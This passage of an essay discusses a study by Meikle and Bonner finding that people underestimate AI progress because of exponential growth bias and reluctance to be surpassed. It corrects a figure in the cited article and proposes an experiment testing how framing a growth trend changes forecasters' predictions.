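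In the study closest to the subject, Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner ran two experiments with several hundred Americans (University of Kansas, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*). They concluded that people underestimate AI partly because of exponential growth bias and partly because they don't want AI to surpass them. Participants resisted the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. If Meikle and Bonner are right, describing the growth rate more clearly would remove only some of the error.

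The article also contains an example of the bias. It says that doubling a penny 64 times gives more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

None of these experiments gave people the same AI trend in two forms and compared their forecasts. Researchers could test this by showing METR's record to experienced forecasters, describing its growth to some as a doubling time and to others as doublings per year. Both groups would forecast a date and a level, first assuming a constant rate and then a slowdown. They would also have calculators, because a difference that disappears once people do the arithmetic would matter for headlines but hardly at all for published forecasts.
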